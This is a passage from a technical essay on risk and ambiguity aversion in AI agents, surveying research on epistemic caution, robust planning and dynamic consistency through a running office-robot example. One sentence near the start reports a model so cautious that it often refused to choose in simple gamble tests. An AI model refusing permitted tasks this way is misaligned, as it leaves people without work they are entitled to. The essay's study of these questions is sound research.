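Recent models mostly lack this kind of risk aversion. Mikaelson and colleagues offered language models an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing against various sure amounts. The certainty equivalent for OpenAI's full-size models rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which counts as perfect neutrality in the paper. Many of the newest models seem to calculate the expected value and ignore everything else. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was more risk averse, and Opus 5.5 was so cautious that it often refused to choose. These tests used only even odds, so they don't show how the models would respond to a tiny chance of disaster.

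Developers can train models to be risk-averse, with mixed results. Dhoot and colleagues wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character with $\alpha=0.01$ and trained four open models, with 9 to 31 billion parameters, to behave as though they were always given that description. The two Gemma models learned the character much more readily than the two Qwen models. But when the researchers changed the format of the choices, the best Qwen versions picked the right option 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for models trained directly on example gambles. The larger Gemma model became too cautious on gambles close to the point of indifference, and all four models showed a stronger preference for immediate rewards.

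In the Gemma models, the training also carried over to choices about lives saved and money for a user, though more weakly than to choices about computing time. A developer who makes an AI cautious about its own resources may therefore also change how it acts on other people's behalf, unless further training or the right payments prevent this.

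## Whether the two uncertainties can be separated in practice

The office robot can easily be cautious about its designer's wishes without being cautious about the scanner, because it has two explicit hypotheses about those wishes and knows how often the scanner jams. But a learning agent has to estimate everything from data, often with the same neural networks. And most experiments on separating the two uncertainties concern doubt about how the world responds to actions, not about the true reward.

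### Utility before or after averaging

Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that is unsure which model $\mu$ of its environment is correct. A model covers both the rewards and how the world responds to actions. If $R$ is the return from one run and $U$ is a utility function, the agent can maximise either of these:

$$\text{aleatoric: }\ \sum_\mu p(\mu)\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[U(R)]\qquad\qquad\text{epistemic: }\ \sum_\mu p(\mu)\,U\big(\mathbb{E}_\mu[R]\big)$$

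They use $U(x)=e^{\beta x}/\beta$, where a negative $\beta$ makes the agent cautious and a positive $\beta$ makes it seek uncertainty. With $\beta=-1/\theta$, the epistemic objective is the same as the multiplier agent's rule. At $\beta=-0.2$, this rule gives Coin a value of 5 and Bet on intent a value of 2.83.

The aleatoric objective of Eriksson and Dimitrakakis treats both uncertainties alike, because its two averages merge into one, and it values Coin and Bet on intent at 2.83 each. Their description of it as sensitive only to the randomness within each model is therefore not quite right. Comparing their two objectives means comparing caution about both uncertainties with caution about the model. An agent cautious only about outcomes would have to find the certainty equivalent under each model and then take the plain average of those. With square-root utility, that makes Coin worth 2.5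 and Bet on intent worth 5. In the smooth ambiguity model, this agent counts as ambiguity *seeking*, because it minds doubt about hypotheses less than it minds coin flips.

### One value function per model

The epistemic objective needs the average return under each model separately. The backward-induction algorithm that Eriksson and Dimitrakakis propose therefore keeps one value function $V_\mu$ per model and repeats three steps in every state $s$ until the values settle:

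1. For each model and action, compute $Q_\mu(s,a)=R_\mu(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T_\mu(s'\mid s,a)\,V_\mu(s')$, where $T_\mu$ gives the probability of each next state.
2. Choose the action $\pi(s)$ with the highest $\sum_\mu p(\mu)\,U(Q_\mu(s,a))$.
3. Set $V_\mu(s)=Q_\mu(s,\pi(s))$ under every model.

The sum over next states averages out the randomness before $U$ is applied. The last step evaluates the same action under every model, because the agent can't act differently depending on which model is true. The algorithm is approximate. It always picks a single action, so it can't hedge by randomizing between actions, and it plans with fixed probabilities $p(\mu)$, so it doesn't account for what the agent will learn as it acts.

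For larger problems, Eriksson and Dimitrakakis adjust the policy gradually, using simulated runs and weighting each model in proportion to $p(\mu)\,e^{\beta V_\mu}$. Simulation can mix the two uncertainties again. If an agent applies the exponential to the return from a single run, it also penalises bad luck in that run, and with $\beta=-0.2$ Coin's value drops from 5 to 2.83. Averaging ten runs per hypothesis before applying the exponential brings it back up to 4.75 but takes more computation.

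Their experiments give little reason to think that epistemic caution matters. In a gridworld, over about 100 runs per setting, the cautious and neutral agents had almost identical regret and differed only slightly in how often they fell. Agents with a positive $\beta$ did worse because they explored too much. The cautious and neutral agents probably differed so little because they learned how the gridworld worked as they moved around, and once only one model is plausible, both behave the same way.

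The other experiment was an option-pricing task with continuous states. Agents with $\beta=-0.01$ and $\beta=-0.1$ behaved much like neutral ones. The agent with $\beta=-0.001$ was overly cautious, and so was one that used CVaR over models. This is the reverse of the expected order, because $-0.001$ is the setting closest to neutral. Noise in training is a more plausible explanation than the agent's attitude, and Eriksson and Dimitrakakis say the method's high variance needs fixing.

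### One risk measure for both

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022) deliberately keep the two uncertainties together in *One Risk to Rule Them All*. They study offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent must learn from a fixed set of data without trying actions itself. A model learned from this data is often wrong about actions the data don't cover, and a policy trained on the model will exploit its errors.

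The 1R2R method trains an ensemble of neural networks, each of which predicts a normal distribution over the next state and reward. To simulate a step, it draws several candidate next states from the pooled predictions, shifts probability toward the candidates with low value, and picks one. With CVaR, the shift can multiply a candidate's probability by at most $1/q$. The policy then trains on a mixture of simulated and real data. An action looks bad if its candidates vary widely, whether because the networks disagree or because each network predicts a wide spread.

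Rigter and colleagues work this out for a simple case. Let $\sigma_A$ be the spread that each network predicts and $\sigma_E$ the spread of the networks' average predictions. CVaR then subtracts a multiple of

$$\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_E^2}$$

A disagreement of $\sigma_E=1$ between the method's networks adds 1 to this quantity when the world is deterministic, but only 0.05 when $\sigma_A=10$. The method is therefore least sensitive to such disagreement where outcomes are most random.

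They tested the method with parts removed, which helps show which uncertainty mattered. In one task, the agent exchanges currency before a deadline while the rate moves at random. In another, it chooses drug doses for simulated HIV patients. The table shows average scores over five training runs, on a scale from roughly 0 to 100, along with the average over the worst tenth of episodes.

| Version | Currency, worst tenth | Currency, average | HIV, worst tenth | HIV, average |
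|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method with CVaR | 64.0 | 78.8 | 53.9 | 73.5 |
| No risk measure | 31.4 | 99.7 | 41.2 | 56.7 |
| One network, no ensemble | 61.3 | 80.1 | 47.3 | 64.3 |

In the currency task, nearly all the benefit came from caution about outcomes, since a single network did almost as well as the ensemble. A designer who didn't mind exchange-rate risk would lose about 21 points on average by using this caution. The ensemble may have helped with HIV treatment, but scores without it varied so much between training runs that the difference could be chance.

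Caution about ignorance mattered more on 12 standard datasets for simulated robots whose movements involve no randomness. Training became unstable on some of these datasets without the risk measure, and on some without the ensemble. On one kind of dataset, a version of the method with a different risk measure scored 93.2 with a hopping robot, compared with 55.3 when Rigter and colleagues removed the risk measure. Removing it made little difference to the other two robots. When they added random forces to the robots, the full method did well on several datasets but badly on others. In one case, its worst-tenth score was 10.8, compared with 60.2 for a risk-neutral method.

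A single risk measure is a reasonable choice when the designer dislikes both kinds of uncertainty and the agent estimates both fairly well. Rigter and colleagues suggest separate settings for the two as future work, particularly when the estimates are poorly calibrated.

### Separate settings for ignorance and risk

Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, provide separate settings for a system that predicts which of several classes a case belongs to. One setting is the CVaR fraction $q$, which controls caution about outcomes. The other is a threshold $\alpha$ for how plausible a probability distribution must be for the system to guard against it. If $\hat p$ is the estimate from similar training cases and $n$ measures how much evidence those cases provide, the system considers every distribution $p$ with

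$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,p)\le\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{n}$$

and plans for the worst of them. With $\alpha=1$ only the estimate itself remains, and with $q=1$ the system is neutral about outcomes but still averse to ambiguity. Setting both to 1 makes it neutral about both.

Suppose the office robot used this rule to estimate what its designer wants from the choices of similar designers, half of whom wanted date order. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $q=1$, the value of Bet on intent would depend on how many there were:

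| Similar designers | Plausible range for $p(w_1)$ | Value of Bet on intent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 to 0.80 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 0.39 to 0.61 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.47 to 0.53 | 4.7 |

A fixed $\varphi$ can't make this adjustment. Löhr and colleagues report that their method avoids catastrophic decisions in classification, in reinforcement learning, and when test cases differ from the training data, with little loss in average performance. The rule guards against errors in predicting events, so a builder would still have to adapt it to reward hypotheses.

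### Learning an attitude from experience

*Beyond Bayes-optimality*, a DeepMind paper, trained agents to acquire each attitude instead of writing it into a formula. The agents chose between two urns of ten marbles, where a green marble gave a reward of 1, a red marble −1 and a white marble 0.

To produce risk aversion, the researchers changed the odds during training. They multiplied the probability of each result by $e^{\beta V}$, where $V$ is the agent's estimate of the result's value, and rescaled the probabilities to sum to 1. With $\beta=-1$, an agent that values green at 1 and red at −1 would draw red about 88% of the time from a half-red, half-green urn. Agents trained this way mostly chose an urn with a guaranteed payoff of 0.

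Producing ambiguity aversion took two stages of training. An ensemble of 20 agents first trained on red, green and white marbles only. Another agent, which saw only a summary of the ensemble's value estimates, then trained on urns that could also contain blue marbles. This agent was then tested on yellow marbles, which neither it nor the ensemble had seen before. The ensemble disagreed more about urns with more yellow marbles. Agents that had lost reward on blue marbles avoided those urns, while agents that had gained high rewards from blue marbles sought them out. The same thing happened in a gridworld with unfamiliar grey marbles. There the cautious agent also collected slightly fewer green marbles, because avoiding the grey ones made the green ones harder to collect.

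These experiments show that training can produce either attitude in a simple setting, though no agent was trained to have both. But the second group may not have been ambiguity averse in Ellsberg's sense. An agent that loses whenever the ensemble disagrees has evidence that unfamiliar marbles are bad, and an ambiguity-neutral Bayesian with the same experience would avoid yellow marbles too. This may be an advantage for a builder, since the agent's caution then depends on how unfamiliar situations have turned out.

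### Optimism helps when experience can correct it

Caution can stop an agent from learning. Suppose the office robot has 100 desks to tidy for one designer, who comes back after the first desk and makes it clear whether date order was right. If the robot files the first desk by date, it earns 10 or 0 for that desk and 10 for each of the remaining 99, for an average total of 995. A worst-case robot that judges each desk separately will scan every time and earn about 500 in total.

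The harm here comes from the short-sightedness, not the aversion. A worst-case robot that evaluates the whole plan would value it at 990 and file the first desk by date. But planning for everything an agent might learn is infeasible in all but small problems, so researchers often add optimism as a substitute that takes less computation.

O'Donoghue (2018), in *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds*, uses the optimistic formula from control as inference, $\tau\ln\mathbb{E}[e^{X/\tau}]$, where $X$ is an uncertain estimate of an action's value. With this formula, the office robot would value filing the first desk by date at more than the scanner's 5, so it would try filing that way. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $L$ steps, O'Donoghue proves that expected regret after $T$ steps grows no faster than $L^{3/2}\sqrt{SAT}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the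 bound on average regret per step halves each time the agent's experience quadruples. The optimism applies only to epistemic uncertainty, because the agent learns nothing from repeating a fair gamble.

Moderate optimism can also help an agent that plans with little computation. Beard, Butts and Gu (2023), in *Feeling Optimistic?*, valued each action at a weighted average of its lowest and highest plausible expected values. In a simulated sailing task with shifting winds, where planning was limited to 500 simulated samples, a slightly optimistic planner earned about 10% more reward than a neutral one. A fully pessimistic planner could do much worse, and a fully optimistic one took needless risks near the reefs. *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* shows that a single setting, the posterior quantile used to judge actions,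 can cover this whole range of attitudes. A high quantile gives uncertain actions a bonus and a low quantile gives them a penalty, and both effects grow with the agent's uncertainty.

### When the agent never sees the true reward

Every time the office robot uses the scanner, it learns something about how often the scanner jams. After 100 uses it knows the rate to within about 5 percentage points. But if the designer never reacts, $p(w_1)$ is still 1/2.

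The gridworld result therefore doesn't carry over to rewards. An agent becomes less cautious about how the world works as it gains experience, but it can stay cautious about the designer's intent for the whole deployment. This lasting caution lowers the average return if the posterior is accurate and protects the designer if it isn't. The TrashBot task is more relevant because the robot's uncertainty about the reward stayed fixed throughout training. In that task, BROIL did far better than a method that was cautious only about outcomes.

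Optimism is also much less useful if the agent can't see the reward. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin near the agent and a large coin farther away. The agent receives the reward for any coin it collects, but can observe that reward only if it has first pressed a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent starts with the same high estimate for both coins, so it takes the nearer one. It observes no reward, so its estimate stays high and it takes the same coin again. It never presses the button, because doing so carries a known penalty and its estimates for both coins are already high.

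*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) combines pessimism about unobserved rewards with a separate effort to observe them. The agent assumes the lowest possible value for any reward it has never observed. Since this alone would discourage it from looking, it spends some episodes only on trying to observe new rewards. After $n$ failed attempts to observe a reward, it puts the chance of success on any given attempt at no more than $1-e^{-b/n}$, where $b$ is a constant. With $b=5$, this limit is 63% after 5 failures, about 10% after 50 and 1% after 500, so the agent gradually stops trying.

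Kazemipour and colleagues prove that the agent gets close to the best worst-case policy in a limited number of steps, although the limit grows as observable rewards become harder to observe. The agent beat the earlier method of Parisi and colleagues on 43 of 48 benchmarks and matched it on the other 5. In one of the main tests, however, the rewards that the agent could never observe were all −10, the lowest possible value, so pessimism about them was bound to be correct. The agent would have avoided these rewards even if they had been high.

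They also assume that the agent observes either the true reward or nothing. An agent with a proxy reward has a harder problem because it always sees a number, which may be wrong. If it treated the proxy as an observation of the true reward, it would become more certain without being better informed.

### What ensemble disagreement measures

When several reward models disagree, the cause might be ignorance of what one designer wants, differences between people, or noise in the labels and training.

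Suppose half of all people want their papers in date order and half want them sorted by subject. Developers ask a random sample of people which they prefer and train each reward model on a different sample. With 10 people per sample, a model's estimate of the share who prefer date order has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so the estimates differ between models. With 1,000 people, the standard error is 1.6 points, and the estimates are nearly all close to one half. If each model scores filing by date at its average value to people, the scores are all about 5. An ambiguity-averse robot would then treat Bet on intent as being as safe as Coin, even though it has no information about which order its own designer prefers.

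This is a mistake only if the robot works for one designer. If it meets a new designer at every desk, filing by date carries ordinary outcome risk, just as scanning does. So the same statistics about people can justify caution about outcomes in one job and about the true reward in another.

Label noise is hard to distinguish from differences between people. A designer who always wants date order but mislabels a quarter of the comparisons produces the same proportions as a population in which three quarters want date order. When Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random to imitate disagreement between annotators, they treated that disagreement as error. Asking the same people to repeat some comparisons would help to separate the two, because day-to-day changes in one person's answers are mostly noise, while stable differences between people are real disagreement.

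Disagreement can also come from the networks. In the DeepMind experiments, the ensemble's members were trained on the same kinds of marbles and disagreed about yellow ones largely because they started from different random parameters. Their disagreement is a useful sign that a situation is unfamiliar, but its size need not match the probability that a designer would object.

Counting evidence, as Löhr and colleagues do, avoids relying on random parameters but doesn't solve the problem of mixed preferences. If 1,000 people are split evenly, counting gives a narrow range around one half, which is useful only if the agent keeps $w_1$ and $w_2$ as separate hypotheses and treats one half as the probability of each. Reward models that average everyone's preferences lose the distinction between $w_1$ and $w_2$. Developers can keep it by recording who made each comparison and fitting a separate reward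 for each person or group, which preserves the fact that filing by date is worth 10 to some designers and 0 to others.

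## Whether the agent keeps to its plan

Most jobs require more than one decision. An agent is *dynamically consistent* if it later carries out the plan that looked best at the start. A neutral agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' theorem is consistent, but an ambiguity-averse one may not be. In Ellsberg's single urn, the worst-case agent changed its mind after learning whether the ball was yellow, and such an agent can also change its mind without learning anything.

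### A reversal without new information

Suppose the designer is away all day. In the morning, the office robot files a stack of papers by date, worth 6 under $w_1$ (date order) and 0 under $w_2$ (subject order). In the afternoon, it can either dust, worth 3 under both hypotheses, or file a second stack by subject, worth 0 under $w_1$ and 5 under $w_2$.

| Afternoon job | Whole day if $w_1$ | Whole day if $w_2$ | Worst case for the day | Worst case for the afternoon |
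|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dust | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| File by subject | 6 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

A robot that maximizes its worst-case reward over the whole day plans to file the second stack by subject, because that guarantees 5 while dusting guarantees only 3. Nothing unexpected happens before noon. But if the robot then counts only the reward it can still earn, it dusts instead, because dusting guarantees 3 and filing by subject guarantees 0.

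Filing by subject was a hedge because it does well under the hypothesis that makes the morning's work worthless. Once the robot leaves that work out of its calculation, it has no loss to hedge against.

A neutral robot with equal probabilities prefers dusting at both times, by 6 to 5.5 for the day and by 3 to 2.5 for the afternoon. The gap is the same because averages add up, so the morning's reward cancels out. Minimums and most graded values don't add up this way. With $\theta=5$, the multiplier robot values the day at 5.48 if it files by subject and 5.15 if it dusts. At noon it values filing by subject at 1.90 and dusting at 3, so it switches too.

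The robot avoids this reversal if it takes the morning's reward into account. It doesn't know whether it earned 6 or 0, so it has to keep both figures and add each to the afternoon's return under the same hypothesis. Dusting then has a worst case of $\min(6+3,\,0+3)=3$ and filing by subject has $\min(6+0,\,0+5)=5$, so the robot keeps to its plan. The multiplier robot can store the same information by multiplying each hypothesis's probability by $e^{-\text{past reward}/\theta}$ and rescaling. Its weights change from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.23 and 0.77. Filing by subject is then worth 3.33 in the afternoon, more than dusting.

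### One worst case for the day or one for each step

The robot can also avoid the reversal by taking the minimum separately at each step. The morning then counts as 0, dusting as 3 and filing by subject as 0. This robot plans from the start to dust, values the day at 3, and has no reason to reconsider, but it passes up a plan that guarantees 5.

Taking the minimum at each step has the same effect as adding hypotheses in which the designer's wishes change at noon:

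| Designer wants in the morning | Designer wants in the afternoon | File by date, then dust | File by date, then by subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date order | Date order | 9 | 6 |
| Subject order | Subject order | 3 | 5 |
| Date order | Subject order | 9 | 11 |
| Subject order | Date order | 3 | 0 |

A set that contains every such combination is called *rectangular*. The last row describes a designer who both times wants the opposite of what the robot has planned. Nobody has reason to expect this designer, but including the row lowers the worst case from 5 to 0 for filing by date and then by subject.

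Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared these two kinds of planner in the appendix to their work on inverse reward design. For reward weights $w_i$ sampled from the posterior and a trajectory that visits states $s_1, s_2, \dots$, the two worst cases are related by

$$\sum_t \min_i w_i^\top\phi(s_t)\ \le\ \min_i\sum_t w_i^\top\phi(s_t)$$

The left side is more pessimistic because it can use a different sampled reward at each step. It is also easier to plan with, since the robot can give each state its lowest sampled reward and run an ordinary planner. The right side doesn't split into a separate reward for each state, so it needs a different method, such as a linear program.

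The per-step version did better in Lavaland, which the researchers attribute to the sample of rewards rather than to consistency. Suppose the robot has drawn only two rewards, one giving lava −10 and mud +10, and the other giving lava +10 and mud −10. A path that crosses one cell of each totals 0 under both, so the whole-trajectory planner scores it at 0. The per-step planner takes the lower reward in each cell and scores the path at −20. A third reward that penalised both terrains would have lowered the whole-trajectory planner's score, but such rewards become rarer as the number of unfamiliar terrains grows. With five terrains, each equally likely to be good or bad, about 20% of samples of 50 rewards contain none that penalises all five. Almost every sample of that size penalises each terrain at least once, which is enough for the per-step planner.

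So the Lavaland result is evidence that per-step pessimism makes up for a small sample. It doesn't show that this pessimism is right when the robot can represent its posterior well. The comparison also didn't test whether robots keep to their plans, because both planners chose a complete trajectory in advance.

The per-step rule also makes the choice of zero point matter at every step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got their best results by setting the average feature values from the training map to zero. They suspect this worked because the test maps usually allowed a route similar to those in training, and they expect the best zero point to depend on the situation.

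### When the adversary chooses

Grünwald and Halpern (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities*, explain such reversals using two games that differ in when an imagined opponent picks the worst case. The opponent chooses a probability distribution before the agent observes anything in one game, and after the agent's observation in the other.

Their main example is easy to adapt to the office. Two thirds of designers want date order, and the robot has to guess whether this one does. It will first see whether there is a plant on the desk, but it has no idea how plants relate to filing. Its best plan is to guess date order whatever it sees, which is wrong a third of the time. But once it has looked, the chance that this designer wants date order could be anything from 0 to 1, whether or not there is a plant. A worst-case robot that updates every distribution in its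 set will therefore toss a coin and be wrong half the time.

Grünwald and Halpern prove that each game has a strategy that is right both before and after the observation. A robot makes a mistake when it plans for the first game and then acts as though it were in the second, as the office robot did at noon when it let the opponent choose again. The first game describes the office robot's situation better because the designer's wishes are the same all day, so filing the second stack by subject remains the right choice.

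The two games lead to the same choices if the opponent gains nothing by waiting. Grünwald and Halpern show that this holds when the set is rectangular, meaning that it contains every distribution formed by taking the probabilities of the observations from one member and the probabilities that follow each observation from any member. The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider introduced rectangularity in 2003 as a condition on sets of priors that guarantees dynamic consistency.

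Liu, Chen and Xu (2021), in *Multistage Utility Preference Robust Optimization*, extend the idea to sets of utility functions, which is closer to doubt about what a designer wants. In their model, the decision-maker's utility function at each stage is uncertain, and the best policy has the highest total expected utility in the worst case. If the unknown function can vary with the history so far, the set is rectangular, and planning backward from the last stage gives a policy that the decision-maker will keep to. If each stage must have the same function for every history, the decision-maker may later depart from the plan, even when the functions for different stages are chosen independently. This can happen because the worst function at the start must apply to every possible history, but once the decision-maker knows which history occurred, it can be the function that is worst for that history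 alone.

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives an example that makes this concrete. An agent is equally likely to start in situation A or situation B, and its rewards depend on an unknown number $t$ between 0 and 1. In A its best action pays $1-t$. In B it can take a safe 0 or a gamble that pays $2t-1$. If it always plays safe in B, its average could be as low as 0, when $t=1$. If it takes the gamble half the time, its average is

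$$\tfrac12(1-t)+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12(2t-1)=\tfrac14$$

whatever $t$ is. So the best plan is to toss a coin in B. But an agent that finds itself in B and reconsiders will notice that the gamble could lose up to 1, and take the safe 0.

Remembering past rewards doesn't help here, because the agent hasn't earned any yet. The gamble was a hedge against what would have happened in A. An ambiguity-averse agent can therefore abandon its plan even if it remembers everything. A risk-averse agent whose utility depends on its total reward can also abandon its plan if it forgets the rewards it earned earlier, but if it remembers them, it always stays consistent, because it values each possible history separately.

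### Why graded aversion has to be constant

Consistency also restricts the shape of $\varphi$. Suppose the square-root robot first earns a guaranteed 50 points and then chooses between dusting, now worth 4.5, and the indexed filing, worth 9 or 1. When planning, it includes the 50 points and values dusting at 54.5 and filing at 54.9, so it plans to file. After earning them, it considers only the next job, values dusting at 4.5 and filing at 4, and dusts instead. With an exponential $\varphi$, including the 50 points would not change its choice.

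Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2026), in *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, prove a general version of this. They call preferences *recursive* if they are dynamically consistent, ignore past consumption, and don't change when everything moves to a later date. Preferences are *monotone* if a plan that gives at least as much discounted utility in every state is at least as good. An agent with both properties must have constant absolute ambiguity aversion, meaning that adding the same amount to every outcome raises the certainty equivalent by that amount. If it also likes hedging, its preferences must be variational, the family in which an adversary incurs a penalty for changing the probabilities. The paper also cites a 2025 result by Savochkin and coauthors that recursive smooth ambiguity preferences imply constant absolute ambiguity aversion. Since only linear and exponential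 functions give this constant aversion, the square-root robot's preferences can't be recursive.

Marinacci and colleagues also generalise rectangularity. Let $I_0$ be the certainty equivalent that the agent uses for a whole plan and $I_{+1}$ the one it uses for uncertainty about the next step. Leaving out discounting, the condition is

$$I_0(X)=I_{+1}\big(s\mapsto I_0(X\mid s)\big)$$

where $s$ is what the agent observes next. Valuing the plan all at once must give the same result as valuing what follows each observation and then combining those values. When both certainty equivalents are plain averages, this is the ordinary rule that the average of conditional averages is the overall average.

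In their model, however, the agent always knows what it has consumed. Its past utility is therefore the same number in every state it still considers possible, and an agent with constant aversion can ignore it. The office robot doesn't know whether its morning was worth 6 or 0, so constant aversion isn't enough to keep it to its plan. That is why the multiplier robot changed its plan at noon despite its exponential $\varphi$.

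### What step-by-step planning allows

Most planning algorithms use *dynamic programming*, which calculates the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément et al., ICML 2026) shows which attitudes to ambiguity are compatible with this method.

Benyamine and colleagues consider an agent that knows its rewards but not the probabilities that its actions lead from one state to another. A policy's expected return depends on these probabilities, so the agent uses a rule $\rho$, such as the average or CVaR, to combine the possible expected returns into one value. They ask when applying $\rho$ at every step gives the same value as applying it once to the whole return. They require the two values to match in every problem where the uncertainty about one state is independent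 of the uncertainty about the others and the plausible transition probabilities form a convex set. They also assume that $\rho$ depends only on the probability distribution of the returns, isn't constant, and never falls when every return rises.

Very few rules meet these conditions. If the unknown transition probabilities are redrawn at every step, only the average, the worst case and the best case qualify. If they are drawn once and stay fixed, the average no longer qualifies.

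Dynamic programming with average probabilities can give the wrong expected return. For example, an agent earns 1 per step until it leaves a state, and it stays each time with an unknown probability $X$, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. With a discount factor of 1/2, its expected return is $\mathbb{E}[1/(1-X/2)]=2\ln2\approx1.39$. Dynamic programming with the average $X$ gives about 1.33, because it treats $X$ as if it were drawn again at each step. But $X$ is the same at every step, so a high $X$ makes the agent more likely to stay each time.

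The graded rules fail for a different reason. Step-by-step calculation repeatedly scales values down by the discount factor and adds independent uncertainties together, so $\rho$ must satisfy

$$\rho(\gamma X)=\gamma\,\rho(X),\qquad \rho(X+Y)=\rho(X)+\rho(Y)\ \text{ for independent } X, Y$$

CVaR breaks the second rule, and the multiplier formula breaks the first. With $\theta=5$, an even chance of 10 or 0 is worth 2.83, but an even chance of 5 or 0 is worth 1.90, which is more than half of 2.83. Benyamine and colleagues use a known representation theorem to show that only the average, the worst case, the best case and weighted mixtures of these satisfy both rules. They rule out the mixtures using the fact that an uncertain transition probability multiplies an uncertain later value.

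An agent that is unsure of its designer's intent has the opposite problem, since its rewards are unknown but its transition probabilities may be known. The theorem doesn't cover this case, but parts of the reasoning carry over. With fixed transition probabilities, the expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards, so the agent can plan with the average rewards, as the mean-reward planner does, even though the designer's wishes never change. If the unknown rewards in different states were independent, the two rules above would still be necessary and would also be sufficient. The mixtures would then still work, because no uncertain probability multiplies anything. For instance, a builder could score each state halfway between its average and its worst reward.

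But reward hypotheses usually link the rewards in different states, as $w_1$ and $w_2$ link the morning's to the afternoon's. The second rule must then also hold for dependent uncertainties, and only the average satisfies it. So for the rewards that matter most here, dynamic programming over physical states alone allows only neutrality.

An agent can plan in other ways, though. Grand-Clément shows that with known transition probabilities and a finite list of reward hypotheses, the best worst-case policy is the solution of a linear program. If $x(s,a)$ is again the discounted number of times the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, the program maximises $v$ subject to

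$$v\le\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)R_{w_i}(s,a)\quad\text{for every } i$$

along with the usual balance conditions on $x$. The set of hypotheses doesn't have to be rectangular, and an agent that never observes its rewards needs only a policy that depends on the current state. The robot therefore doesn't need to remember its morning to carry out the whole-day plan. It needs that memory only if it keeps working out afresh what to do.

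Unknown transition probabilities are harder to handle. In general, even calculating the worst-case return of a given policy can be computationally intractable. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, prove that rectangular sets are the only ones that work with dynamic programming for every reward function. Researchers had proposed other sets to make the agent less pessimistic, but the best-known alternative has the same worst case as the smallest rectangular set that contains it, so it does not reduce the pessimism. An agent that is unsure of both its rewards and its transition probabilities may have to accept a rectangular set for both.

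### Does inconsistency harm the designer?

A robot that works for someone else should be judged by what its designer gets, even though inconsistency is often criticized for letting others exploit the agent. When the office robot abandons its plan and dusts, the designer gets 9 or 3 instead of 6 or 5. If the two hypotheses are equally likely, this raises the average from 5.5 to 6. The designer loses only the guarantee of at least 5, which matters if they made the robot cautious because the probabilities might be wrong.

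The harm is clearer when a plan requires preparation. Suppose the robot can file by subject in the afternoon only if it prints labels in the morning, which loses 1 point. Printing labels and filing by subject brings a total of 5 or 4 points, depending on the hypothesis, while dusting without labels brings 9 or 3. The robot prints the labels because that plan has the better worst case, but at noon it changes its mind and dusts. The designer ends up with 8 or 2, a point less under each hypothesis than if the robot had planned to dust all along, and no attitude to ambiguity or risk could justify that loss.

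Inconsistency also makes a robot harder to supervise. A designer who approves the plan in the morning has approved something the robot won't do.

### Remedies

A robot that foresees that it will change its mind avoids the waste, but it may become too cautious. Suppose it could also spend the whole day tidying shelves for a guaranteed 4 points.

| How the robot decides | What it does | If $w_1$ | If $w_2$ | Worst case |
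|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commits to its whole-day plan | Files by date, then by subject | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Foresees its change of mind | Tidies shelves | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Takes the minimum at each step | Tidies shelves | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Doesn't foresee its change of mind | Files by date, then dusts | 9 | 3 | 3 |

The robot with foresight knows that it would dust in the afternoon, so it values filing in the morning at 3 and tidies the shelves instead. It does better by its own standard than the robot without foresight, but it would give up as much as 1 point to commit itself to the original plan. The builder can make this commitment possible by storing the policy and having the robot follow it.

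Rectangular sets make commitment unnecessary and let the robot use ordinary planners, but their extra pessimism grows with the length of the job. Suppose a robot with a broken scanner has 100 desks to tidy for one designer. It could file half the desks each way and be certain of 500 points. If it instead assumes the worst reward separately for each desk, it values all filing at 0, so it dusts every desk for 400 points. This pessimism makes more sense when errors differ from one situation to another, as a reward model's errors can, or when the robot has only a small sample of hypotheses.

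Enlarging the state falls between these two. Keeping one running total for each hypothesis is practical if there are only a few, and it was enough for the office robot's day. It fails when the plan hedges between different things that might happen, as in Grand-Clément's example. Benyamine and colleagues suggest larger states as one way around their theorem, along with nested rules that apply a measure of caution again at each step. Nested rules allow dynamic programming, but it is harder to say what attitude to the whole return they imply.

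Commitment is the best of these remedies when the designer's wishes are fixed and the robot knows how its actions work. The main difficulty comes when the robot has to recalculate, for example after a power cut. In Grünwald and Halpern's analysis, the best worst-case plan is also a best response to one particular probability distribution, so the robot can store that distribution and maximise its average reward under it when it recalculates. For the filing day, this distribution puts all its weight on subject order, and filing by subject still scores higher under it in the afternoon, by 5 to 3. If several actions tie under this distribution, the robot also has to store how it planned to choose between them, such as the coin toss in situation B.

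The stored distribution is reliable only for events that the plan covers. It gives date order a probability of zero, so the robot can't use it to interpret a lunchtime note from the designer asking for date order. A builder should therefore commit the robot to a policy that includes a response to such notes, rather than to a fixed list of jobs. If the policy doesn't cover a message, the robot should go back to its original posterior, update that, and make a new plan.

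## Whether the agent will ask its designer

The office robot could avoid many of these problems by asking its designer how to file the papers. Whether it asks depends on how much reward it would give up to hear the answer, which depends on its attitude to ambiguity. An ambiguity-neutral robot never expects a free answer to leave it worse off. An ambiguity-averse robot may value the same answer more than a neutral robot does, place no value on it, or give up reward to avoid hearing it.

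### Good's theorem

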